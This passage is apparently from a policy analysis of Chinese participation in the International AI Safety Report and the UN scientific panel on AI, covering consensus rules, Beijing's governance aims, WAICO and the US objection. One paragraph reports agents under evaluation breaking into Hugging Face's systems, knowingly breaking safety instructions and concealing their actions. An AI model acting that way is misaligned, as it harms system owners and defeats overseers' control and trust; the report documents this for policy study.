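Other findings relate more directly to Chinese practice, though again the panel does not name China. It cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. It adds that governments and other powerful institutions have a growing incentive to use media control to shape what models produce. It also describes how AI lets governments and businesses monitor whole populations. The panel's two Chinese members evidently did not keep this material out of the report. They may have accepted it, been outnumbered or never objected.

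#### What the report leaves out

The panel does not discuss any of China's AI regulations, although China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. It does refer to the European Union's requirements for reporting serious incidents, to hundreds of decisions by European data protection authorities and to American approvals of medical software. Its examples of companies that restrict their own most dangerous models are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as they were in the Safety Report's November 2025 update.

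Having two Chinese experts on the panel might have made an obvious difference here, but apparently it did not. The members had only about three months to cover topics ranging from farming to child safety, so the omission may simply reflect haste. They admit that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places.

The panel lists several meetings where governments, scientists and companies already talk to one another, including the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held every year in Shanghai, and the summits that began at Bletchley. It considers all these meetings partial and ad hoc, and calls a permanent UN platform "one promising option".

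Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation, paid for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. China is not among the donors. The report's web page offered the executive summary in Chinese, but the full text came out only in English and French. Xinhua's *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026), the state news agency's Chinese-language story on the launch, left out the computing figures and the two Chinese members.

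### What "broad consensus" commits a member to

Under the disclaimer that includes the phrase "broad consensus", members may disagree with individual points, but they also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings". "Unilateral" is probably a mistake for "unanimous".

Song and Wang have each put their name to a report and affirmed that they agree with most of its findings. Because that agreement is general, it would be unfair to quote the line on authoritarian capture as Song's opinion, or the passage on open models as Wang's. But neither could dismiss the whole report as foreign work without contradicting what he affirmed.

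Under the disclaimer, nothing in the report represents the official position of any state, including those whose citizens helped write it, and mentioning a government's actions does not imply that the UN accepts them. This also protects the Chinese government, which can praise the panel and still reject any particular finding.

This arrangement makes it easier for 40 people from very different political systems to publish together, but it also hides how far they disagreed. The Safety Report's original rules let a member of the advisory panel put a dissenting view in a footnote. The UN report has no signed dissents, so readers cannot tell whether the Chinese members were comfortable with it or had unsuccessfully opposed several passages.

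### The thematic briefs

Oweke notes that the panel's thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. In July the members listed likely subjects for the briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules, but the first two covered other subjects.

The first brief came out on 21 September 2026 and dealt with an incident from that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a system that plans and acts on its own to reach a goal. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it and surroundings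 that allow it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

The panel concluded that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and, more seriously in its view, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security between states. Zeng voices much the same worries in Beijing. The panel, which has two Chinese members, has now raised them too, although the evidence came from an American company.

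The second brief, dated 22 November, is closer to the interests of developing countries. It covers how a country can gain the ability to use AI without building a leading model. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel set out three routes: using existing systems, running or adapting openly available models, and building new ones. The choice should depend on the problem, the resources and the country's priorities. Every route requires data, skills, suitable computing power and working institutions. The panel found that, of these, data has the most lasting value and currently attracts the least investment.

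Countries could achieve what the panel calls "sovereign AI" at modest cost by adapting open-weight models with rented computing power. Chinese companies stand to gain from this advice because they make many of the strongest open-weight models. Xinhua may have chosen the parts of the brief that suit China best. Its story includes the panel's call for effective guardrails on frontier models, but not the July report's earlier warning that adapting an open model can weaken its safeguards.

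The choice of subject is weak evidence of Chinese influence, because the General Assembly had asked for the panel's work to support capacity-building and several members have built their careers on it. Leslie Teo leads a project at AI Singapore that makes open language models for Southeast Asia, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded groups that do similar work for African languages.

Neither Song nor Wang has a documented part in any of the three publications. The preliminary report lists them as members but does not attribute sections to anyone. The resolution allows the panel to set up working groups and elect up to three vice-chairs, but the UN's member list gives neither man such a role. The UN's press release for the first brief quoted Bengio and Qinghua Lu, an AI engineering expert at Australia's national science agency. Xinhua's story on the second brief names no panel members.

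## The case for Chinese participation and the charge that it is nominal

Neither Song nor Wang has visibly influenced the UN panel's reports, and nobody has published Zeng's comments on the Safety Report. Supporters of Chinese participation still think it matters a good deal because American and Chinese companies build almost all the leading AI models. They argue that an assessment without Chinese scientists would lack evidence, and that people in China could dismiss it as a Western document. They also think governments can negotiate more easily once they accept the same facts. Sceptics answer that the participation is nominal because the listed Chinese participants have little influence on the text and cannot commit Beijing to anything.

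Nobody seriously disputes the starting point, but the rest of the argument needs more support.

### What Chinese scientists add to the evidence

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) called Chinese inclusion "a crucial component of the report's success" because of China's part in developing advanced AI. The paper discussed who might take over the Safety Report from Britain and wanted, at a minimum, a host that could attract the countries most involved in building and using advanced systems. It gave the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, a mixed score for inclusiveness, partly because China was unlikely to join as an equal partner. Some of its authors had a personal stake in the question. Kwan Yee Ng was already writing for the Safety Report, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now leads the Wuzhen programme with Zeng.

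The 2026 edition contains Chinese evidence. According to China Daily, Bengio's team highlighted the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework and the voluntary commitments that 17 Chinese companies made through an industry alliance. A foreign researcher who reads Chinese could probably have found both.

It is much harder to find out how Chinese companies such as DeepSeek test their models before release, and academics in China do not necessarily know more about this than academics elsewhere. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, and according to the United Nations report, even government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Wang may know more than most about how such companies work, but both bodies rely mainly on published research, so he would struggle to include inside knowledge in a report. Chinese scientists can usefully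 tell their colleagues which Chinese papers matter and how officials apply a rule in practice, but this does not fill the biggest gap in the evidence, which is how companies test their models internally.

### Whether Beijing would dismiss a Western report

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argued in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that excluding leading AI countries "would significantly undermine the Panel's credibility and legitimacy". But they were writing about government seats on a proposed council of 40 states that would have overseen the scientists. Two scientists who represent no government may not give the panel the same credibility and legitimacy.

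Maria Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair, told reporters at the July launch that its report was "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because the panel does not prescribe policy, according to the United Nations transcript. She did not mention the report's Chinese authors. She said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and reached the same conclusions. As co-chair, she has an interest in saying so, but few other members have described the discussions in public.

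In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks to the India AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* (2026), António Guterres makes a different case: "The future of AI cannot be decided by a handful of countries." According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), when he presented the panel's first report, he described its members as a group dedicated to helping close "the AI knowledge gap". On this view, China belongs on the panel for the same reason as Senegal or Chile. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) similarly credits Song and Wang with making the assessment "more comprehensive from a Global South perspective".

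Supporters disagree about why China should take part. Its two seats out of 40 look meagre if the reason is that it builds about a third of the world's notable models, but they are generous if China is simply one of 193 UN members.

Participation does not guarantee attention, either. Three Chinese reviewers and a Chinese writer worked on the Safety Report, but Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, had not finished reading it by the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*. She thanked Bengio for the report and called it "very, very long"; the Chinese translation ran to more than 400 pages. The report had only come out in late January, however, and a single dry remark is weak evidence.

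What an assessment covers may matter more than who contributes to it. Pouget and colleagues warned that an assessment limited to the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries, possibly including China, that worry more about missing its benefits. The Safety Report's scope has since narrowed in the 2026 edition.

### Whether shared facts make agreement easier

In February 2026, Guterres hoped the UN panel would give governments a shared baseline that would move them from philosophical debates to technical coordination, according to Islands Business' *AI governance redefined to make human oversight count*. At the July launch, Bengio gave a more practical reason for working internationally, saying that people can use AI for cyberattacks across borders, so no country can deal with the problem alone.

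Scholars of scientific advice mostly rely on precedent. Pouget and colleagues say that a shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but that it does not guarantee cooperation. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) suggests that direct work between scientists can make the subject less political, and cites the Safety Report as a promising example.

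Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, helped bring about several arms control treaties. But the governments that signed those treaties had their own reasons to limit weapons, so the scientists' contribution is hard to isolate. The article also compares Pugwash with the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Yao and Zhang draft statements with Western colleagues. It does not compare Pugwash with either of the formal assessments.

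In July, an AFP reporter put it to Bengio that climate scientists had spent decades describing the problem and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that turning evidence into policy was the job of the Global Dialogue, and that scientists were free to campaign outside the panel. That is a fair division of labour, but it means supporters can claim only that agreed facts remove one obstacle to a deal. Two governments that both believe AI is dangerous may still refuse to slow down because each fears the other will keep going.

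### The charge that the participants commit nobody

The sceptics are right that none of these scientists can bind the Chinese government, but no one else in either body can bind a government either. In 2024 the American nominee to the advisory panel was Saif M. Khan, an official at the US Department of Commerce, according to Bengio's interim report, while China's nominee was an academic. The 2026 edition names China among the nominating countries but not the United States, so sending an official evidently did not commit the American government to the project.

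Scientists can still persuade governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a group of Chinese "policy entrepreneurs" who have long warned about catastrophic AI risks. They won official backing for the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie attributes that backing mainly to Beijing's wish to take part in global discussions, and says that Chinese leaders' immediate priority is economic growth. So people with views like Zeng's can get officials in Beijing to listen, but that is far from setting policy.

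A nominee can also do more than submit comments. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, said he worked as a conduit to his country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). If Zeng did the same, he could have used his single seat to bring in the views of many Chinese researchers and share the findings with them. There is no public account of whether he did.

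### The charge that they are too few and too far from the text

None of the 2026 Safety Report's lead writers, chapter leads or four core writers works at a Chinese institution. The report lists nine people in these roles, all either independent or at institutions in Europe and North America. The secretariat is British and Canadian.

China is not alone in this. Ng appears to be the only one of the 33 writers from an institution outside Europe and North America, which leaves India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil with none. The project looks like a Western one with a narrow circle of writers, and there is little reason to think that anyone singled China out. A sceptic could reasonably reply that this further weakens the project's claim to be international.

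It is harder to call Yao and Zhang tokens, because they helped convene the first of the International Dialogues before the Safety Report existed. That meeting was partly meant to inform intergovernmental processes, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

The advisory panel is weak by design. Pouget and colleagues complained that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control. The UK government says the chair and the panel agreed on the procedures. Both accounts could be true if Britain wrote the rules and the nominees then accepted them. In that case, China's nominee, like the others, agreed to a role in which he could only advise.

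The influence of Song and Wang, two of the UN panel's 40 members, depends on how the panel reaches decisions. They would lose any vote on which the other members were united. But Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on". If she meant that literally, any member could block a sentence, and Song and Wang had far more power than their numbers suggest. However, under the report's disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point, which implies that they could be overruled.

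### The worry that they soften the findings

If Chinese members did have that kind of power, the charge of tokenism would fail, but there would be more reason to worry that people close to a government might soften findings it dislikes. It is hard to make both complaints at once, because members with no influence over the text cannot soften it. Both could be true only if the other writers softened the text in advance to keep Beijing involved.

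Seoighe, from Ireland, is the only nominee known to have objected that the Safety Report was too gloomy. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records his view that its tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers feeling that nothing they did would help. He also wanted later editions to cover human rights assessments and AI's effects on education and democracy. No one else, including Zeng, recorded an objection on the page of differing views.

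Zeng would be an odd choice for a government that wanted to play down catastrophic risks. He told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed both a call to pause giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives these examples. Its publisher, MIRI, is an American research group that campaigns on extinction risk and welcomes Chinese allies. The examples are little evidence of how Zeng would treat a passage on censorship or surveillance, where Beijing has more to lose from frank language. The UN panel, at least, kept its warnings about authoritarian capture and media control.

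When the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving a Russian-nominated expert, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The account records no such complaint about either Chinese member, although Washington has made a broader charge of authoritarian influence.

The need for consensus probably softened the UN report somewhat. Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. That would happen with 40 scientists from any mix of countries. No published evidence shows that a Chinese participant weakened a finding in either body, but neither body publishes its drafts or reviewers' comments, so such a change could easily have gone unnoticed.

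### Independence and government ownership

The IPCC handles this problem differently. Governments help choose its experts and decide what they will cover, and the scientists then write the full report. Delegates from 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the scientific consensus. A government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it later as foreign work.

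The IPCC's process takes five to seven years, and Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused it of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval by governments the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. The delay alone would leave a report on AI badly out of date, since top scores on one very hard exam for AI models rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Government approval would also give Beijing and Washington a say over every sentence on subjects sensitive to them, such as surveillance for Beijing and the concentration of computing power for Washington.

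Serving in a personal capacity avoids this. Song and Wang do not need Beijing's permission to accept a finding, and Beijing cannot send the text back. Britain told the Assembly that trust in the panel's independence and scientific rigour was among the "essential ingredients for the Panel's legitimacy". But the same arrangement means that Beijing has not agreed to the text, so it can reject a finding without having to explain a change of position.

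A scientist's independence also depends on who pays them. Morse and colleagues proposed an expert committee that would exclude anyone currently employed by a government or a company. Depending on how strictly the UN applied it, such a rule could have excluded staff of Chinese state institutes as well as the panel's members from American technology companies. The Assembly settled for requiring members to make disclosures and promise not to take instructions.

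Some arrangements fall in between. The UN committee on atomic radiation lets governments supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but not approve them. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which adds to their standing. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this would suit AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. The council proposed by Morse and colleagues would have let any member state add a dissenting footnote, much as countries attach reservations to treaties. China could then have accepted most of a report while openly objecting to a few lines.

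Pouget and colleagues wanted two assessments, a UN report that governments would help write and a faster report run by independent scientists. They warned that a UN process led by scientists alone could dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that governments can confer. The Assembly created something close to the process they warned about. At the July launch, Bengio said the panel had not followed the IPCC because truth gets distorted when people mix it with their preferences. He added that people who had watched the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

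### Where the two sides part

Supporters and sceptics can agree on who took part and what the rules allowed. Their disagreement comes down to several questions of fact:

- Did Chinese participants supply evidence or correct mistakes that the other writers would have missed? Drafts and reviewers' comments would help to answer this.
- Did anyone, Chinese or not, get a well-supported finding weakened or removed for political reasons?
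- Can one or two members of the UN panel block a sentence that the others support?
- Do officials in Beijing use either assessment, and would they have ignored it if no Chinese scientist had worked on it?
- Have China and the United States ever settled a point in negotiations more easily because both accepted the same assessment?

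## What Beijing wants from international AI assessment

Chinese officials have said far more about how countries should govern AI than about how scientists should assess it. Their views on assessment appear mainly in speeches on governance, in joint statements with developing countries, and in a few remarks their delegate made when the General Assembly appointed the UN panel. They want the UN to be the main forum and every country to have an equal say. They also want open access to AI models and more help for poorer countries to build and use the technology.

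### The official position

Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, set out China's principles for AI governance at the UN in September 2025, a month after the General Assembly created the panel. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), he said that all countries have a right to develop AI and to take part in governing it as equals, and that governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". He called the UN the "main channel" for this work and welcomed the panel and the Global Dialogue as important platforms. He also urged countries to resist "overstretching" the idea of national security. Chinese officials commonly use that phrase to criticize American restrictions on technology.

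Ma did not define "main channel". Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), two scholars at Fudan University, give it a fairly modest meaning in *以联合国为“主渠道”的全球人工智能治理进程*. In their interpretation, the UN would connect the many bodies that already deal with AI and bring their rules closer together, but would have no exclusive authority over them. They support the policy but acknowledge that the UN's work on AI is scattered across many offices, that most of its AI rules are not binding, and that the need for consensus keeps it away from sensitive topics.

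The most authoritative recent statement is President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Xi asked countries to encourage open source, recognise the UN's important role and agree on a framework for governing AI "at an early date". He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, and said China would let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system.

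Openness suits both the Chinese companies that release open-weight models and the countries that use them. It also depends more on business decisions than any other part of the policy does. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a private discussion that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, helped to run that July. Participants said China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomatic commitments. But they also saw commercial pressure pushing Chinese companies towards staged releases and a mixture of open and closed models. If that continues, developing countries could get less from Chinese openness even if official statements stay the same.

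### China's own initiatives

China has put forward several initiatives of its own since 2023. Most are statements or plans that bind nobody.

- Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a statement of principles, and Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, later summed it up as governance discussed and promoted by all, with benefits shared by all, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). It also supported talks on creating an international AI governance body under the UN, as Jiang and Jiang note. Xi still cited the initiative in July 2026.
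- In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus. China followed it with an action plan that September and, by Jiang and Jiang's count, has since held three training workshops with the UN.
- The Global AI Governance Action Plan came out at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The text in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good". At the 2026 conference China's state planning agency issued a further plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security.
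- The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of these initiatives with a founding treaty and member states.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the day the 2025 action plan appeared (Cao, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), so it is not part of the UN. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. He also said China was still working to get the organisation running, according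 to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standards policy in China, lists three priorities for WAICO: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Reviewing the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks is not among them, so WAICO, at least as its founders describe it, is not a rival to either scientific assessment.

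At a briefing in New York on 31 July, Fu said WAICO would complement the UN, which he called "the main channel and the main platform", according to China Daily (2026). António Guterres had already welcomed it in Shanghai as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, was a little more guarded at Fu's briefing and said the UN should remain "the inclusive home for AI governance".

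Founding WAICO outside the UN is in some tension with making the UN the main channel. Jiang and Jiang, writing before the signing, warned that bodies outside the UN divide governments' attention and may lead some to neglect the UN's work on AI. They had the European Union, the OECD and Western technology alliances in mind, but WAICO will also need staff, money and ministers' time.

### What China asked of the UN panel

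China's publicly recorded position during the negotiations on resolution 79/325 was that of the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that issues joint statements with China. Iraq's delegates read out the statements, and Kenya's negotiated for the bloc. The statements don't show which demands mattered most to China, or whether it privately disagreed with any.

The bloc's first concern was development. In January 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) said the panel should help states use AI to meet the UN's development goals. In February it suggested five topics for the panel under opportunities, two under governance and only one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems". The list was explicitly incomplete, so the count is a rough guide at best. But by March the bloc was asking for the panel and the Dialogue to keep their focus on sustainable development.

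Beijing also wanted governments to have much more control than they eventually got. The Group of 77's proposal of 14 March borrowed from the IPCC. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau to lead the work, and independent scientists would serve in working groups below them. The bloc argued that the panel needed clearly defined roles for both states and scientists to have political legitimacy and scientific credibility. It also said that it "strongly rejects" a selection committee, because states would elect the bureau and the scientists would be chosen on agreed criteria.

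The final resolution does not provide for a government plenary or a bureau elected by states, and governments' nominations of experts are not binding. When the Assembly adopted it in August, the Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to compromise on its core priorities, "first and foremost" capacity-building. Ma's praise a month later suggests that China found the result acceptable.

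When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development. Britain's representative focused instead on how the panel would work, asking the members to agree on procedures for handling evidence and disagreements and to publish them.

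The Group of 77's own statement that day was closer to China's. The group backed the whole list of panel members, regretted the call for a vote and asked for technology transfer as well as capacity-building (Group of 77, 2026). The panel later devoted its second thematic brief to capacity-building.

### Why a UN body suits these aims better

China helped design the UN panel but had no comparable role in founding the Safety Report. At the UN, China is a member by right, holds a permanent seat on the Security Council and can negotiate alongside a bloc that includes most of the world's states. This position gave China a say in the panel's mandate, though it doesn't let China edit the panel's reports.

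The UN panel's subject matter also suits Beijing better. Beijing tells poorer countries that AI will help them develop, so a panel that also covers AI's benefits is more useful to it than a report that now concentrates on frontier risks. Beijing may also worry that findings about dangerous models will strengthen the case for restricting open models, including those from Chinese companies. That would be a reasonable concern, but Ma, Xi and Fu did not raise it in these speeches.

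China's request to the panel was close to the mainstream among governments. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the first Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Most of the other groups put safety first.

China nominated a member of the Safety Report's advisory panel for all three editions. Ma and Xi did not mention the report in their speeches, but that is not enough to show that Beijing has rejected it. Xi did not mention the UN panel either, although its first report had come out 16 days earlier.

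### A fair forum or a favourable one

Two readings of China's position are common. The generous one is that China wants a forum where every state has a say, because a few rich countries and companies have made most of the decisions about AI so far. The suspicious one is that China prefers the UN because it can win more votes there, and because discussing training courses and computing access leaves less time to discuss China's own censorship and surveillance.

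Some people outside China support the generous reading of Beijing's aims. Moses Jeres, a counsellor at Zambia's UN mission, said at Fu's briefing that most African countries lack computing power rather than ambition or talent, and that the promises made in Shanghai were "of real consequence". Developing countries have their own reasons, independent of Beijing, to ask for such help. China also accepted the panel's limit of two members per nationality.

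Some of the official language fits the suspicious reading better. Ma and Xi talked about sovereignty, civilisations and development, but neither mentioned human rights. The July 2025 draft resolution had listed human rights as a subject for the Global Dialogue, alongside open-source software and open models. The Group of 77 also unsuccessfully proposed a plenary of governments, which would have given Beijing a more direct way to influence the panel. But the IPCC has government members too, and the bloc included democracies such as Brazil and India, so the proposal alone is poor evidence that Beijing wants to censor scientists.

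If Beijing did hope to steer the panel away from surveillance and media control, it had little success with the first report.

WAICO may be a better test, because China proposed it and hosts it. SESEC counted 37 members in August, including Russia, Belarus and Iran but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa. None were G7 or European Union countries. Participants in the Brookings discussion called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, but ten of the 29 original signatories on SESEC's list are African.

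Joining WAICO does not necessarily mean siding with China against the United States. Kazakhstan signed up about three weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips and AI, at an American summit. SESEC worries that because most members have limited technology of their own, they could later end up adopting Chinese standards along with Chinese systems, even if nobody requires them to.

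The two readings overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. China benefits when developing countries have more say, so it can both want fairer rules and expect to gain from them. Fairness and self-interest would conflict if an international body asked for something fair that could hurt Beijing's interests, such as safety test results from Chinese developers or a study of how Chinese police use AI. Ma, Xi and Fu offered nothing of that kind.

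### What officials say about loss of control

Chinese leaders now discuss loss of control in words similar to the Safety Report's. Xi said in Shanghai that countries should keep AI "always under human control" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

That was a notable statement from a head of state, but Xi did not explain what he meant by loss of control. He did not mention superintelligence or human extinction, both of which Yi Zeng discusses in public. The summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) kept the line about human control but omitted the one about loss of control. This may mean nothing, since the ministry was shortening the speech, but it suggests that its staff did not consider the phrase the main news.

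"Controllable" is also a broad word in Chinese policy. An official who promises controllable AI might mean that a person can shut a system down, that the system won't produce banned political content, or that the United States can't cut off China's chip supply. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-owned Global Times, quotes the founder of the chip company Moore Threads, who wants computing power to rest on "independence and controllability". He is talking about China's reliance on foreign suppliers. In the same article, the dean of Tsinghua's public policy school names content security and data security as current public concerns.

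More technical documents state the concern more clearly. The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns about self-improving AI, which is recognisably the same problem that the Safety Report describes. China also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. Ma did not mention the concern in his 2025 speech at the UN, but for three years it has appeared in texts that China wrote or signed.

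Beijing still wants to build and use AI quickly. Xi spoke of innovation before risk, and said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with "both speed and stability". When asked about regulation at the July briefing, Fu said too much of it would stifle innovation, but that giving companies free rein could expose societies to danger. Neither man proposed slowing development, although Zeng had done so in the Party's newspaper.

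Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). Others thought recent American actions and the newest models had already begun to change minds in Beijing. Xi's remark is some evidence for the second view, but a requirement that Chinese companies test models for loss of control before releasing them would be much stronger.

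## Washington's objection to the UN panel and its withdrawal from the Safety Report

In February 2026 the US government was not on the list of governments backing the new edition of the Safety Report, and it voted against appointing the members of the UN scientific panel. China voted for the members and kept its nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

### From consensus to a vote

Six months earlier, the United States had not blocked the UN panel. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, and Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, said the consensus sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. That same day, American diplomats demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it, according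 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The UN's summary of the meeting records no American comment on the AI resolution.

Washington let the resolution pass, but in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which approved of the speech, took him to mean that the UN would never dictate American AI policy.

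On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly considered António Guterres's 40 nominees for the panel. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to the Associated Press article *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

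Washington's objection was specific to the AI panel. According to the United Nations, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's inspection unit without a vote at the same meeting.

### The American case

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and complained of the "nontransparent way" it had chosen the panel's members. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies open to influence from authoritarian regimes "seeking to impose their vision of controlled surveillance societies", the Associated Press reported. She does not name a country in the published accounts, but China is the obvious candidate.

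The charge of overreach looks weak against the panel alone, because its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy and nobody has to act on them. It makes more sense as a worry about what governments might do with the reports. The resolution that set up the panel also created the Global Dialogue, and Guterres opened the first session in July by calling for a global governance system for AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. The panel's own report described a permanent UN platform as "one promising option". An American official could reasonably fear that an agreed account of AI's dangers would become the basis for international rules, and that these would fall heavily on American companies, which build so many of the leading models. But the United States could oppose such rules when somebody proposed them, without opposing a review of the science.

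Lovelace's criticism of the selection was better founded, since the UN has not named the unsuccessful applicants. Governments also had to appoint the panel's members before anyone knew how the members would settle disagreements. Oweke writes that governments left the resolution vague "out of political expediency". At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides the rules of procedure.

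Lovelace's complaint is weaker because the United States let the selection method pass in August when it could have voted against it. She could still fairly criticise how openly the UN had applied the method.

Ukraine gave the most concrete example of possible authoritarian influence. Its representative supported creating the panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom he described as Russia's nominee. He said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The same worry could apply to Haitao Song, who has official ties in China. Such influence is hard to rule out because the panel's procedures are unpublished.

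Events since then give the charge little support. China and Russia together have three of the panel's 40 members. The July report includes passages on "authoritarian capture" and surveillance, which would be unlikely if authoritarian governments controlled it. By the time Lovelace spoke, China and the Group of 77 had also failed to secure a plenary of governments to oversee the scientists.

### What other states answered

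Spain's representative replied most directly to the objection about overreach. Speaking also for Costa Rica, which with Spain had led the negotiations on the resolution, he said AI created an interdependence that required governance "that no State can build by itself". Mexico's representative defended the selection, saying it had involved a "profound sense of reflection and diligence". He and the Group of 77 regretted that anyone had called a vote.

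Other supporters of the panel shared some of the American concern about procedure. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, told the panel's members that their independence would be "essential to its legitimacy". Britain asked them to publish their working methods. These governments evidently thought the panel could deal with such problems after it started work, whereas Washington treated them as a reason to vote no.

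The United Nations summary does not mention Lovelace's remark about authoritarian regimes, and it records no reply to it.

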